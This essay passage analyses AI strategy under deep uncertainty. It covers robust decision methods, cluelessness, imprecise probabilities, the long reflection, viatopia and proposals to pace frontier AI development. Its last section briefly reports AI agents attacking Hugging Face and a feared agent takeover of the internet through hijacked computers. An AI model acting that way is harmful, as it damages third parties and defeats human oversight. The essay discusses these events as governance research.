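Analysts begin by listing the available actions, the uncertainties outside anyone's control, the standards by which different people would judge the results, and the ways these might be connected. A computer combines them into hundreds or even millions of scenarios, each pairing one guess about how the world works with one strategy. People then propose a strategy, and the computer searches for futures in which it fails. Lempert and colleagues divide the work this way because people are good at spotting patterns and inventing solutions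 but often ignore inconvenient facts, while a computer will search for counterexamples even to ideas that people favour.

Their test of a strategy is close to the regret rule. The strategy should do reasonably well compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of futures and by every party's standards. If one group cares most about growth and another about the environment, the analysts score the strategy by both standards, so nobody has to settle whose values are right.

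The same procedure can repair the losing option in the example. The search shows that keeping options open fails when anyone can build a catastrophic weapon, so the government adds an emergency power to shut down dangerous laboratories if inspectors find that such a weapon has become cheap. If this power raises the score in that future from 0 to 35 and lowers the score in each of the others by three points, the revised plan scores 67, 27, 32 and 35. Its lowest score is 27, its greatest regret is 25 and its average is 40.3, so it wins under all three rules.

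The inspectors' finding is a signpost, an event agreed in advance that triggers a change of course. Most robust strategies are adaptive in this way. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) gives the example of a climate policy with a safety valve, which ensures that countries reduce emissions without the cost getting too high.

That idea came out of a full trial of the method on global sustainable development over the twenty-first century. The team simulated three fixed policies, called Stay the Course, Slight Speed-Up and Crash Effort, under many combinations of economic growth and success in separating growth from pollution. It scored the results by several measures, including one for quality of life in rich countries and one that gave weight to the environment worldwide. No fixed policy was robust. The team then tried strategies built around a near-term milestone, looked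 for the future in which each did worst, and arrived at one called Safety Valve, which it judged robust. It traced Safety Valve's own worst case through incomes and death rates in poorer countries, and also ran the strategy through a set of deliberately surprising futures.

RAND's own experts stood in for the interested parties, so the trial shows that the method can find and repair weaknesses in a plan, but not that real governments would accept the result. Nobody can yet check whether Safety Valve would have worked for a hundred years. The method's users hope that, with enough scenarios, one will resemble what actually happens closely enough for the plan to cope. But even a million runs of one model vary only what its programmers thought to vary, so an economic model that leaves out AI can't reveal a surprise about AI.

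Work on AI policy has so far used the method's advice more than its computation. In their review of AGI forecasting, Sarma and colleagues say that a good strategy is flexible enough to pursue different objectives, adaptive to unanticipated developments, and robust to shocks. They recommend matching each decision to its own kind of evidence: governments should fund innovation steadily whatever date they expect for AGI, adjust workforce policy when they see effects in the labour market, and base safety measures on what AI systems can do. The review doesn't generate thousands of futures or test a policy against them.

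Signposts also need time to work. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that some credible forecasters expect AGI within one to four years, which could be too soon for much of the preparation they describe. They think annual assessments would be too slow.

The choice of futures can also bias a stress test. Testing a ban on open-weight models against CFG's scenarios would make the ban look better than it should, because those scenarios leave out every future in which such models are available and do little harm.

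### What nobody can foresee

All these methods assume that someone can judge, at least roughly, how an action would turn out in a given future. In 2000 the philosopher James Lenman argued that we are clueless about nearly all the consequences of our actions, since even helping a stranger across a road has effects that last as long as humanity does.

Greaves argues in *Cluelessness* that such effects don't fade with time and that the good ones don't reliably cancel the bad. The number of people affected grows from one generation to the next. Random effects do cancel to some extent, but the size of their total tends to grow with the square root of their number. If an act has 10,000 later effects, each as large as the benefit to the stranger and equally likely to be good or bad, their total is on average about 80 times as large as that benefit, in one direction or the other. So nobody can be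 much more than 50% confident that helping the stranger makes the world better overall.

Greaves argues that this need not affect the decision. For every story in which helping the stranger leads to a murderous dictator, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping does. The two possibilities cancel in the expected value, leaving only the foreseeable good of helping. She calls this *simple* cluelessness and considers it harmless.

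Lenman objects that this reasoning relies on the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal probability when there is no more reason to believe one than another. The general rule contradicts itself. When someone is about to take a book from a shelf, the rule gives a one-half chance that it is red if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but one tenth if they are ten colours. Greaves concedes that the general rule is false but replies that some restricted version must be true, since we rely on one when we call a coin flip even, as do doctors when they draw conclusions from a medical trial. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between simple and other cases fails, and that the problem is worse than she believes.

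Greaves does see a serious problem in what she calls *complex* cluelessness. It arises when there are reasons to think that one option's unforeseeable effects would tend to be much better than another's, other reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is the Against Malaria Foundation, which hands out bed nets. Charity evaluators count the young children whose lives the nets save. But saving children also changes the size of the population, because the survivors may have children themselves and because parents may have fewer children when more survive. There are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. Some critics also worry that foreign money for health care lets local governments neglect it.

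These arguments are asymmetric, so they don't cancel out as the stories about dictators do. The choice between slowing AI development and pressing ahead is similar, because the dangers on each side may differ in size.

### Ranges instead of single probabilities

One response is to represent some uncertainties with *imprecise* probabilities instead of single numbers. An imprecise probability is a range, or more exactly a set of probability functions, each consistent with the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) recounts the idea's long history. Its appeal is clear in this field, where the cost estimates that Thorstad compares for work on biological risk range from 12.5 cents to $3.1 million per year of life saved.

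Choosing with ranges of probabilities requires another rule, such as *maximality*, under which an option is permissible unless some other option is better on every probability function in the set. Suppose the government in the example can say only that each of the original three futures has a chance of between 20% and 60%. Keeping options open is then better than the permanent regime under every allowed combination of probabilities, so the regime is impermissible. Racing is better than keeping options open under some combinations and worse under others, so both are permissible.

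Allowing for unforeseen futures makes the rule more permissive. For example, we can add the cheap weapon and let its probability be anything from zero upwards, keeping the limits on the other futures unchanged. Once that probability can exceed 12%, the permanent regime is best under some combinations of probabilities, so the rule allows all three options. Even this calculation is too optimistic, because it uses known scores for a future that nobody had foreseen.

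Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, finds that the maximality rule conflicts with many of the priorities that effective altruists have proposed. His best-known comparison is between the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets, and Make-A-Wish, which grants wishes to critically ill children. Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, illustrate this comparison with invented numbers. The nets are worth 10 to the child they save, and the wish is worth 1 to the child who receives it. The value for future generations is −100 if people exhaust the world's resources and 50 if they don't. With the wish, the chance of exhaustion is 30%, so the total expected value is 1 − 30 + 35 = 6. With the nets, population growth could put the chance anywhere from 30% to 80%, so the total ranges from 15 down to −60. The nets are better than the wish if the chance is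 below 36% and worse if it is above, so the maximality rule allows a donor to choose either charity.

Greaves is not satisfied with the maximality rule either. It implies that a donor in this position should pick either charity and stop worrying, but a difficult choice between charities doesn't feel like that. A stricter rule would permit an option only if no rival beats it on *any* function in the set, but that often forbids every option. Greaves tentatively prefers to say that it is indeterminate which options are permissible. This describes the donor's discomfort well but doesn't help them choose.

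Longtermists could reply that the ranges are narrower than this in the cases they care about. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that any plausible degree of imprecision undermines their argument. They don't think a reasonable person would include even one probability function on which work against AI risk saves only 0.001 lives per $100 in expectation. Kollin and colleagues call this overconfident. Even if we knew that extinction would be bad and a benevolent superintelligence good, they argue, we would still have to know whether our actions make those outcomes more likely, and attempts to steer can backfire. Cutting nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence, research on new pathogens could help people build weapons, and warnings about a catastrophe could give someone the idea of causing one.

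The case made by Kollin and colleagues is stronger when we account for possibilities nobody has thought of. A list of risks can include a catch-all entry for them, as Bostrom's did, but there is no principled way to give that entry a probability, or to say whether the possibilities in it favour one policy or another. Kollin and colleagues conclude that the sets of probabilities should be very wide. Their argument is strongest for general support of "AI safety", whose effects depend on the reactions of many people. It is weaker for narrower measures, such as reporting a known flaw in a system that controls a power station, where the harm and the remedy are both immediate.

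### Setting aside what nobody can judge

Most people would still choose the nets, because they would base the decision on the two children and leave out the distant future. Kollin and colleagues call this *bracketing* and show that it can mean two different things.

*Bottom-up* bracketing goes through the people affected one at a time and drops anyone for whom it is unclear which option is better. In the donation case, it drops future generations and compares 10 with 1, so the method favors the nets. But it can go badly wrong. Suppose two plans affect Ann, Ben and Cara, and nobody has any idea how likely a certain event is.

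| | Ann | Ben | Cara | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First plan, event happens | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| First plan, event doesn't happen | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| Second plan, event happens | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Second plan, event doesn't happen | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

It is unclear which plan is better for Ben or for Cara, so a decision-maker using bottom-up bracketing ignores them both. The decision-maker then chooses the first plan because it is better for Ann, although the second does more good whether or not the event happens.

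*Top-down* bracketing avoids this by looking for the largest groups for which the comparison is clear. Here the whole trio is such a group, so it recommends the second plan. In the donation case, the largest such group is the two children, so it still recommends the nets. Kollin and colleagues prefer this version. *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026), an entry in an essay competition on cluelessness, instead builds a person-centred response on the bottom-up version that Kollin and colleagues reject.

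The results also depend on how one divides up the world. If Ben and Cara were a married couple and counted as one household, bottom-up bracketing would favor the second plan, because it gives the household 20 and the first gives it 10. Kollin and colleagues suggest that regions of space and time may work better than people as the units, because different choices lead to different people being born. Nobody has shown which regions to use, and different regions could lead to different advice.

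Both versions can also rank options in a circle, with X above Y, Y above Z, and Z above X. Someone who followed such a ranking one step at a time might pay for each swap and end up with their original option and less money. Kollin and colleagues give a rule for sequences of choices that prevents this, but they aren't sure it is the best one. They suspect it sometimes fails to recommend gathering information when that seems clearly right, which would be a serious fault in a rule for making decisions under deep uncertainty.

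They think bracketing favours helping people in the near future over trying to shape the distant future. A commenter on *Bracketing cluelessness*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about the paper, questions whether this counts against work on AI. Many people who worry about AI think it could soon kill the same children who sleep under the nets, so the risk can't be set aside as a matter for distant generations. This is a good point, but a donor would also need some confidence that a particular AI project makes those children safer. If the project might just as well backfire, bracketing would set aside its effects on the children along with its effects on everyone else.

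### Best guesses and common sense

The traditional reply is that people should settle on a best guess and act on it. A donor who has thought hard about population growth might put the chance of exhausting the world's resources at 33%, which would make the nets worth 10.5 and the wish 6. Greaves acknowledges that this may be the right answer. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, reports that Mogensen calls it the "Naive Response", on the grounds that no single number could reasonably sum up so much uncertainty.

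Elga's *Subjective probabilities should be sharp* uses a pair of bets to argue for precise probabilities. Suppose Maria thinks the chance of an event is somewhere between 10% and 80%. The first bet costs her $10 if the event happens and pays $15 if it doesn't. The second pays $15 if it happens and costs $10 if it doesn't. Each bet looks good at some probabilities in her range and bad at others, so the maximality rule lets her refuse both, even though taking both would earn her $5 whatever happened. A precise probability would have led her to accept at least one.

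Someone who uses ranges can reply that Maria should evaluate the two bets as a single plan. That works when she knows which bets are coming, but a government seldom knows which choices it will face next year. But *Should you go with your best guess* disputes the positive arguments for always having a determinate belief. If those arguments fail, we may have no reason to think most projects are good for the far future in expectation, or to think they are bad or exactly neutral.

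Taking an average over the range doesn't clearly help either. Kollin and colleagues point out that someone who finds a precise probability arbitrary should find a precise weighting of probabilities just as arbitrary. They are right in theory, but in practice a government that picks an AI policy acts as though it had made a guess, and writing the guess down at least lets others criticise it. Lewis's title suggests treating an estimate as *fragile*, meaning that more thought is likely to change it a lot, which is a useful middle way. A fragile estimate can still guide an urgent decision, but when the decision can wait, the fragility is a strong reason to investigate first.

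Another, common-sense reply is that people already face this kind of uncertainty in ordinary life. Greaves notes that choosing a career, having children or raising taxes to pay for schools also involves strong reasons on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them. Most people use their judgement and move on, and we would worry about someone who couldn't. Perhaps donors and AI policymakers should do the same. But a person who chooses a career usually finds out within a few years how it is going and can often change it, while nobody gets that kind of feedback about the next million years.

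People can also rely less on forecasts by ruling out some actions on moral grounds. On most moral views it is wrong to kill, deceive or subjugate people for speculative benefits, and rules against doing so matter most when the speculation is weakest. A government that accepted these rules would reject the permanent world regime without using the table. But the rules wouldn't help it choose between racing and keeping options open if it could pursue either without violating anyone's rights. And as Greaves observes, any plausible moral theory gives some weight to consequences, so non-consequentialists still face the problem.

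### When keeping options open is worth it

Option value is the value of being able to choose later, when more is known. It is especially appealing under deep uncertainty because nobody has to know now which future is best. Lempert and colleagues build it into their aim of choosing near-term actions that shape the options available to future generations.

Suppose the government paused before committing itself and learned which of the three futures it was in. It would then race if AI were easy to align (90 in the first table), impose the regime if it were hard (40), and race if AI were prone to tyranny (40). If the three futures are equally likely, the average is 56.7, compared with 45 for the best choice it could make without learning anything. The pause is therefore worth at most 11.7 points, and if delay would lose more than that, the government should choose at once. Option value depends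 on research and monitoring as well as delay, because a pause is worth nothing if nobody learns anything during it.

The value of pausing also depends on who makes the later choice. Suppose the people in charge after the pause choose the best option with probability g and otherwise choose the worst one, through malice or incompetence. The worst options score 40, 0 and 5, an average of 15. Pausing is then worth 56.7g + 15(1 − g), which exceeds 45 only if g is above 72%. If the pause leaves decisions to a dictator, a hostile AI or a public that is no longer used to governing itself, committing early to a decent arrangement could be better. But people who want to lock in their own values make the same argument, and they are rarely good judges of whether their successors would choose worse.

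Delay can also allow irreversible changes. While one government waits, a rival may seize control, a company may release model weights that nobody can take back, or people may gradually lose the economic power they would need to change course. Suppose a pause yields no answer for several years, the later deciders are certain to choose well, and there is a 5% chance each year that someone else forces the worst option first. The pause is then worthwhile only if the answer arrives within about six years. The chance that nobody has forced the worst option is 74% after six years (0.95⁶), which is above the 72% threshold, but 70% after seven (0.95⁷), which is below it.

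Every policy also closes some options. Slowing AI preserves the chance to decide later how to use it, but people who are ill now may miss out on a cure. A treaty that forbids settling space keeps the stars unclaimed only if it includes an enforcement power, which could become permanent. A government that pauses AI development at home keeps its own choices open only if other governments pause too.

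## Intermediate states to aim for

Someone who doesn't know which long-run future is best may still have a view on what condition society should be in when it makes its most important choices. Several philosophers have proposed aiming for such a condition without deciding in advance which future should follow. The best-known proposal is the long reflection, a long period of safety in which humanity works out its values before doing anything irreversible.

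### Safety, then reflection, then action

Ord set out a three-phase plan in *The Precipice* (2020). Humanity would first reach existential security, where existential risk is low and stays low. It would then reflect on what it wants, and only after that try to achieve its potential, for example by settling other stars. Keeping risk low matters because, as *What is existential security?* points out, even a very low yearly risk makes catastrophe practically certain eventually if it never falls.

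Ord suggested that the reflection might take centuries or more. MacAskill suggested longer periods in early interviews, which MichaelA collected in *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020). He imagined 10 billion people spending 10,000 years debating what is valuable, and another time he mentioned a million years. He compared this to the time a person should spend thinking before choosing a career. If civilisation lasts a billion years, 10,000 years is the same fraction of that time as about seven hours is of an 80-year life.

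During that time, people would improve whatever seems useful on almost any moral view, such as intelligence, empathy and knowledge of the world. AI would supply arguments and perhaps new kinds of experience, but at least at first, people would judge what is right. MacAskill thought it would be reckless to tell AI systems to work out what is right and then do it. If some disagreements persisted, different parts of civilisation could pursue different aims.

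His later book *What We Owe the Future*, which *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* quotes at length, adds some practical detail. Many different societies would coexist, and fairly free migration would give some evidence of which ones people prefer. International rules might stop any one culture from growing large enough to conquer the rest. Lying and brainwashing would be off limits, especially for people in power.

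### What waiting would cost

Waiting would forfeit only a tiny fraction of the galaxies humanity could reach. The expansion of the universe carries some of them out of reach every year, but *The Precipice* puts the annual loss at about one part in five billion. A wait of 10,000 years would therefore give up about 0.0002% of them, and a wait of a million years about 0.02%. One commenter on the forum discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* defends waiting on these grounds. Bostrom argued that a small cut in existential risk is worth millennia of delay, and the commenter reasons that, if so, a wise society should also be willing to wait before it launches a superintelligence with today's values.

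A civilisation that stays on one planet while it reflects is exposed to whatever could destroy that planet. Suppose the remaining risk of extinction is 0.1% a century and settling other stars would eliminate it. Humanity would have about a 90% chance of surviving a 10,000-year reflection and less than one chance in 20,000 of surviving a million-year one. Even the shorter reflection would have to make the future about 11% better to make up for the risk. How long it makes sense to reflect depends far more on how safe the world has become than on the number of galaxies.

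The reflection would also require sacrifices from the people who live through it. Felix Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubts that 500 generations would sacrifice their own interests for people more remote from them than the builders of the pyramids are from us. If the population were 10 billion and people lived for 80 years, well over a trillion people would live and die before the reflection ended. Many of them could live very well, since they would be safe and might be rich, but they would have to go without whatever society had put off as irreversible. The hardest case is a cure for ageing. A commenter in the forum discussion finds it unrealistic to fund research on Alzheimer's disease while forbidding anyone to live past 120 for the next few millennia. Stocker adds that people might stay committed to the reflection only if they lived long enough to see it finish, but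 whether to extend lives that far is one of the questions the reflection was supposed to settle.

AI might make the wait much shorter. Stocker reports an estimate that all the thinking humans have ever done took about 10³⁶ operations, while a planet-sized computer could perform 10⁴² every second, enough to repeat all of that thinking a million times. MacAskill now also thinks that the reflection might not take long in calendar time. Stocker replies that people would have to build such a machine first, and could make their irreversible mistakes on the way. Stefan Torges raises another doubt in the subtitle of *How long is the long reflection?*, which Forethought published in November 2026. He writes that AI can speed up learning but not "becoming". The people who have to live by a conclusion may need years to accept it, or may never accept it, even if a computer could reach it in a second.

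### Who would enforce it

Stocker's main objection is that humanity might have to make a momentous and possibly irreversible choice before the reflection began, because eliminating the risk of nuclear war might require a world government or one power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. During the reflection, any group that expected to gain enough by reaching the stars first would have a reason to break the agreement, and the others, expecting this, would have a reason to break it sooner.

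Hanson (2021), in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*, thinks a long reflection would require a government far more intrusive than one that only prevented wars and pandemics. Within a few decades, many small choices by people who influence one another add up to changes that are too hard to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would mean controlling ordinary life. People would also grow used to a static world and might come to think it ideal. If ending the regime required a strong consensus, any small group could block the decision, and the regime might last forever. If the world consisted of 20 blocs, each independently 90% likely to agree to end it, the chance that all 20 would agree would be about 12%.

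Ord shares some of this worry. He fears that a single world state could lead to global totalitarianism or lock in bad values, and he would prefer only the minimum binding constraints needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. A commenter in the forum discussion suggests that the reflection itself should likewise forbid only changes that nobody could reverse even in principle, and allow those that are just very hard to reverse. Hanson answers that almost anything short of extinction can be reversed with enough effort. He is right that somebody has to decide how much effort is too much, and that this gives them power. But his objection, while very strong against a ban on every lasting change, is weaker against a short list of forbidden acts, such as launching self-copying spacecraft, because the list would need much less policing.

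A static society might also reason badly. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that people who misunderstand the world tend to fail at war, trade and engineering. Without these pressures, ideas could spread because they are pleasant to believe or because doubting them harms a person's social standing. Without economic growth, one person could gain only at another's expense, and people would use moral arguments to fight over resources. Migration would be a misleading guide to which societies are better, because a society that lives off its neighbours can be attractive to move to. The post admits that the long reflection doesn't clearly rule out growth. It recommends reflecting while the economy grows and people settle other galaxies, but the first settlers could then make permanent claims before anyone knew how to divide space.

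Stocker also questions whether there is an answer to find. He draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that genuine values can be incompatible, as the ideals of classical antiquity and Christianity have proved to be over two thousand years. If Berlin is right, reflection could still help people correct factual errors and find better compromises, but they would no longer have that reason to wait for a consensus.

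### Viatopia

MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of a broader idea. In his essay *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026), he uses the title word for a society that has not yet reached a near-best future but is well placed to do so, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be like. Similarly, lost hikers can climb to higher ground and look around before they know where they should end up.

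MacAskill contrasts this with two other approaches to progress. Utopianism means choosing an ideal society and aiming for it. Its record is poor even apart from the atrocities committed in its name, because each generation's ideal has looked plainly wrong to later ones. The other approach is to solve the most urgent problems one at a time, which Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering and the futurist Kevin Kelly called protopianism. MacAskill sees much to like in it but thinks superintelligence will bring too many large problems at once, and people will need a way to prioritize them.

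His positive proposal borrows from the philosopher John Rawls, who used "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill suggests that there are *societal primary goods*, which would help a society whatever future it was aiming for:

- material abundance
- advanced science and technology
- enough coordination to prevent wars and other competition that does more harm than good
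- the ability to benefit from trade
- a very low risk of catastrophe

Wealth, technology and the absence of war would help a society reach bad destinations as well as good ones, since a tyrant also benefits from them. MacAskill therefore adds conditions, which he calls provisional, to help a society steer toward the good ones. Many futures should remain possible, and people should have both the ability and the wish to reflect on their values. Public deliberation should let better arguments win over time, and decisions should give people as much as possible of what they value. This arrangement should be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it.

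A footnote in the newsletter edition, *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, defines a viatopia more exactly, as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible future. By MacAskill's estimates, the world today falls far short, since he values the future at 5% to 10% of the best feasible one even if humanity survives.

The exact definition includes some strange cases. A society with a 60% chance of a best feasible future and a 40% chance of extinction has an expected value of 0.6, so it qualifies despite the high risk. A society locked into a future worth exactly 0.5 also qualifies, although it has no options left. An alternative definition in the same footnote, for people who don't think value can be measured on a scale, requires a very high probability of a near-best future and a very low probability of an astronomically bad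 one. This excludes both cases and is closer to what most people would expect from a waystation.

### What it might look like

The January essay promised further essays on what viatopia would look like in practice. As of April 2026, Forethought's page on William MacAskill listed no others under that name. It did list several works on parts of the subject, including a global convention to govern an intelligence explosion, world government after AGI, and an international project to build AGI.

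MacAskill was a little more specific in an interview with Wiblin (2026), *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*. The open questions are who should hold power (humans, AIs or future generations), how widely to share it, when to make the major decisions, and by what process. His model is the convention that wrote the United States Constitution, which fixed a way of making decisions and left room for experiment. He wants power widely distributed, partly because any single ruler would probably have mistaken values. For the same reason, he would rather see a coalition of democracies build superintelligence than one country alone. If each of five countries independently had a 20% chance of becoming authoritarian, the chance of all five doing so would be about one in 3,000. But the chance of at least one doing so would be 67%, so the coalition would have to be able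 to function with an authoritarian member.

Older proposals could also count as viatopias. Robert Nozick described a "meta-utopia" in which communities pursue different ideals, anyone may leave, and no community may impose its ideal on another. This scheme depends on people being able to leave, which would be hard to guarantee for a digital mind running on its owner's computer. Eric Drexler's "Paretopia" relies on abundance. If AI made the economy a thousand times larger, a group whose share fell by half would still have 500 times as much as before, so nearly everyone should care more about reaching that abundance than about enlarging their share.

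### Directions instead of a destination

Governments with opposed ideologies may not agree even on an intermediate state. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) therefore ask only how each should change its present position if superintelligence is coming. They call this a "vector field" approach, after the mathematical object that assigns an arrow to every point in a space. Someone who gives a policy goal emphasis X today should give it emphasis f(X) under the special circumstances superintelligence would create. The method is useful only if f follows some pattern, because otherwise every ideology would need a separate analysis.

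One such circumstance is that everyone bears the risk. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI could die if superintelligence goes wrong, so anyone who gives any weight to fairness should want her to share in the benefits. Another is that nobody knows who will build superintelligence first. Since most people would rather have a secure moderate income than a small chance of a fortune, they would benefit from sharing the winnings, which would act as insurance. Most people would also prefer certain control over their own life to a 10% chance of controlling ten lives.

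Extreme wealth changes the argument most. Giving everyone alive $40,000 a year would take 5% of world output if the economy were 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, or about six doublings. That growth would take around 200 years at the past century's rate per person, but Hanson has argued that the economy might double every year or even every month after human-level AI. In a world that rich, whether a wealthy state gave anything at all would matter much more than whether it gave 0.1% or 10% of its income.

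It matters whether f adds to people's emphasis on a value or multiplies it. Suppose one person gives equality an emphasis of 4 and another gives it 0. If superintelligence adds 2 to everyone's emphasis, they move to 6 and 2. If it doubles everyone's emphasis, they move to 8 and 0, and the second person has no reason to change. The argument from abundance works by multiplication, because wealth magnifies a faint concern for the poor or for farm animals but can't create one.

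The directions can also conflict. Bostrom and colleagues recommend fast progress, great caution and a wide distribution of power. They also recommend *conditional stabilisation*, which means that somebody must be able to impose order in time, perhaps through intensive global surveillance, if the world would otherwise suffer a catastrophic failure of coordination. That is more modest than policing a long reflection, because the power would stay unused unless the danger appeared, but whoever held it could misuse it. One reader, in *Notes on Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, couldn't tell how much of what matters the list covers. Bostrom and colleagues don't claim that it is complete.

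### Whether these targets can guide a choice

Viatopia has the same difficulty. MacAskill objects that solving problems one by one gives us no way to decide whether to speed AI up, to cure disease and create abundance, or slow it down, to gain wisdom and security. But his own list doesn't settle this either, since abundance and technology favour speed while a low risk of catastrophe favours caution. To choose, a government would need weights for the items or an estimate of each policy's effect on the value of the whole future.

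The contrast with Popper is also less sharp than it looks. Popper favoured piecemeal changes partly because people can undo them when they go wrong, so he too would have objected to curing a disease by giving one company permanent control of AI. The remaining difference is that aiming for viatopia involves looking for dangers to the long-run future before they become urgent, which is useful but modest advice.

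Stability and openness conflict more deeply. An arrangement that is hard to overturn also preserves its mistakes. The US Constitution, for example, barred any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the import of enslaved people. Suppose a society has a serious moral flaw, and each century it has a 5% chance of correcting the flaw and a 5% chance of losing its good institutions. It has an even chance of correcting the flaw in time. If harder rules for change cut those figures to 1% and 0.5%, its chance rises to two in three. If they instead cut the figures to 0.1% and 0.5%, its chance falls to one in six. Entrenchment therefore helps only when it blocks bad changes more effectively than good ones. One reader of MacAskill's newsletter suggests never settling on a final answer, so that society always stays open to improvement. This would avoid locking in a mistake, but it could also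 mean never acting on a correct answer.

Some critics think we already have the institutions we need, and that governments should break up monopolies, tax harms such as pollution, redistribute some income and leave the rest to competitive markets. This proposal has the great advantage of being specific. Economists have shown that, under ideal conditions, competitive markets leave no way to make one person better off without making another worse off. But a world with one very rich person and eight billion miserable ones can meet that standard, so a good outcome would depend heavily on redistribution. A tax on harms also requires a decision about what counts as a harm. If a government believes that digital workers can't suffer, it will set the tax on their suffering at zero, and competing companies will produce as many of them as they can sell. Markets could supply several of the goods on MacAskill's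 list, but they wouldn't correct the moral beliefs behind the tax.

### How anyone could tell

Nobody can observe the expected value of a society's future, so evidence that the society had reached a viatopia would have to come from the separate conditions. The table lists some possible signs that outsiders could check.

| Condition | Sign that a society has it | Sign that it is losing it |
|---|---|---|
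| Low risk of catastrophe | Independent estimates stay low for decades, even as new technologies arrive | Inspectors lose access to weapons or AI projects |
| Open options | Emergency powers end on the date their makers promised | Leaders keep renewing them, or someone makes a permanent claim to space |
| Reflection and fair deliberation | Governments reverse major policies after losing an argument | Critics lose their jobs, or opinion narrows without new evidence |
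| Stability | Those who lose elections and court cases accept the result | One person or company could suspend the rules |
| Shared power | Several groups can each block a seizure of power | The state no longer needs anyone's consent to function |

A reversal that leaves powerful people worse off is the most informative of these signs, because a society that changes course only when its rulers benefit hasn't shown that it can correct them. It would usually be easier to tell that a society had left a good intermediate state than that it had reached one. One irrevocable monopoly on force would be enough to show that it had left, while a century of good behaviour might only mean that nobody had yet tested its institutions. Even a society's departure could go unnoticed if the machines that enforce the law were secretly loyal to a few people, so inspectors would have to examine the machines as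 well as the constitution.

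## Actions proposed for steering, and how they fare across futures

Preparing society to make its most important choices well has to start with laws, contracts and training methods that people could adopt soon. In the introduction to Forethought's *Better Futures*, MacAskill says the strongest argument against his approach is that nobody knows how much such work can achieve. The main proposals are to slow AI development, share control of it, shape the character of AI systems, put expiry dates on rules for digital minds and space, and build AI that helps people deliberate. Each could prevent one bad outcome while making another more likely.

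### Pacing AI development

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools a slowdown would need, because AI might begin designing its own successors faster than anyone can understand or control, but they didn't ask any company to slow down yet (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories call their proposal an "option to buy time" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they disagree among themselves, so their support for building these tools doesn't mean they would agree on when to use them.

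Others have asked for much more: a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it. By late 2025, over 50,000 people had signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute calling for this ban, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

A company that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies each get 3 if both slow down and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does.

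Now suppose inspectors have a probability d of catching a company that races, and a company they catch loses 2 from its payoff. Racing is then worth 4 − 2d against a company that paces itself and 1 − 2d against one that races, so pacing is better in both cases once d is above one half. Without a penalty, inspection helps only by letting a company stop pacing when it learns its rival has cheated.

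*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), a plan that Anthropic's chief executive published in September, gives two reasons for slowing AI development: AI has begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the whole internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He argues that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

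His plan begins with independent evaluators who work inside each company with the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

In November, Amodei proposed principles for a law that would apply only to frontier AI companies. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to develop its successors, except for safety work. A regulator could extend the wait and could also block training or deployment when a model passes a capability threshold without matching safeguards, but Amodei doesn't say where the thresholds should be.

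A fixed wait slows development proportionally more as AI research gets faster. If each generation of models takes 180 days to develop, a 90-day wait makes the cycle 50% longer. If AI cuts development to 30 days, the same wait makes the cycle four times as long. The wait would limit any company to about four generations a year, however fast its AI worked. A company might avoid the limit by improving its models in many small steps, none of which counts as "much more capable".

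Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of the wait. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company also postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027, to improve alignment and protect the model's weights. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving over 100 more. According to Diario TI, Amodei describes these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

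OpenAI has also paused training. Altman said the Hugging Face attack forced the pause, Axios reports. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says the company halted some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

These pauses show that a leading company can stop for weeks without collapsing. The Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* says Anthropic's shares rose 5% on the day it announced the delay, though one day's trading is weak evidence. It also says both companies have kept releasing frontier models. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, but nobody has shown that the pauses made a takeover less likely.

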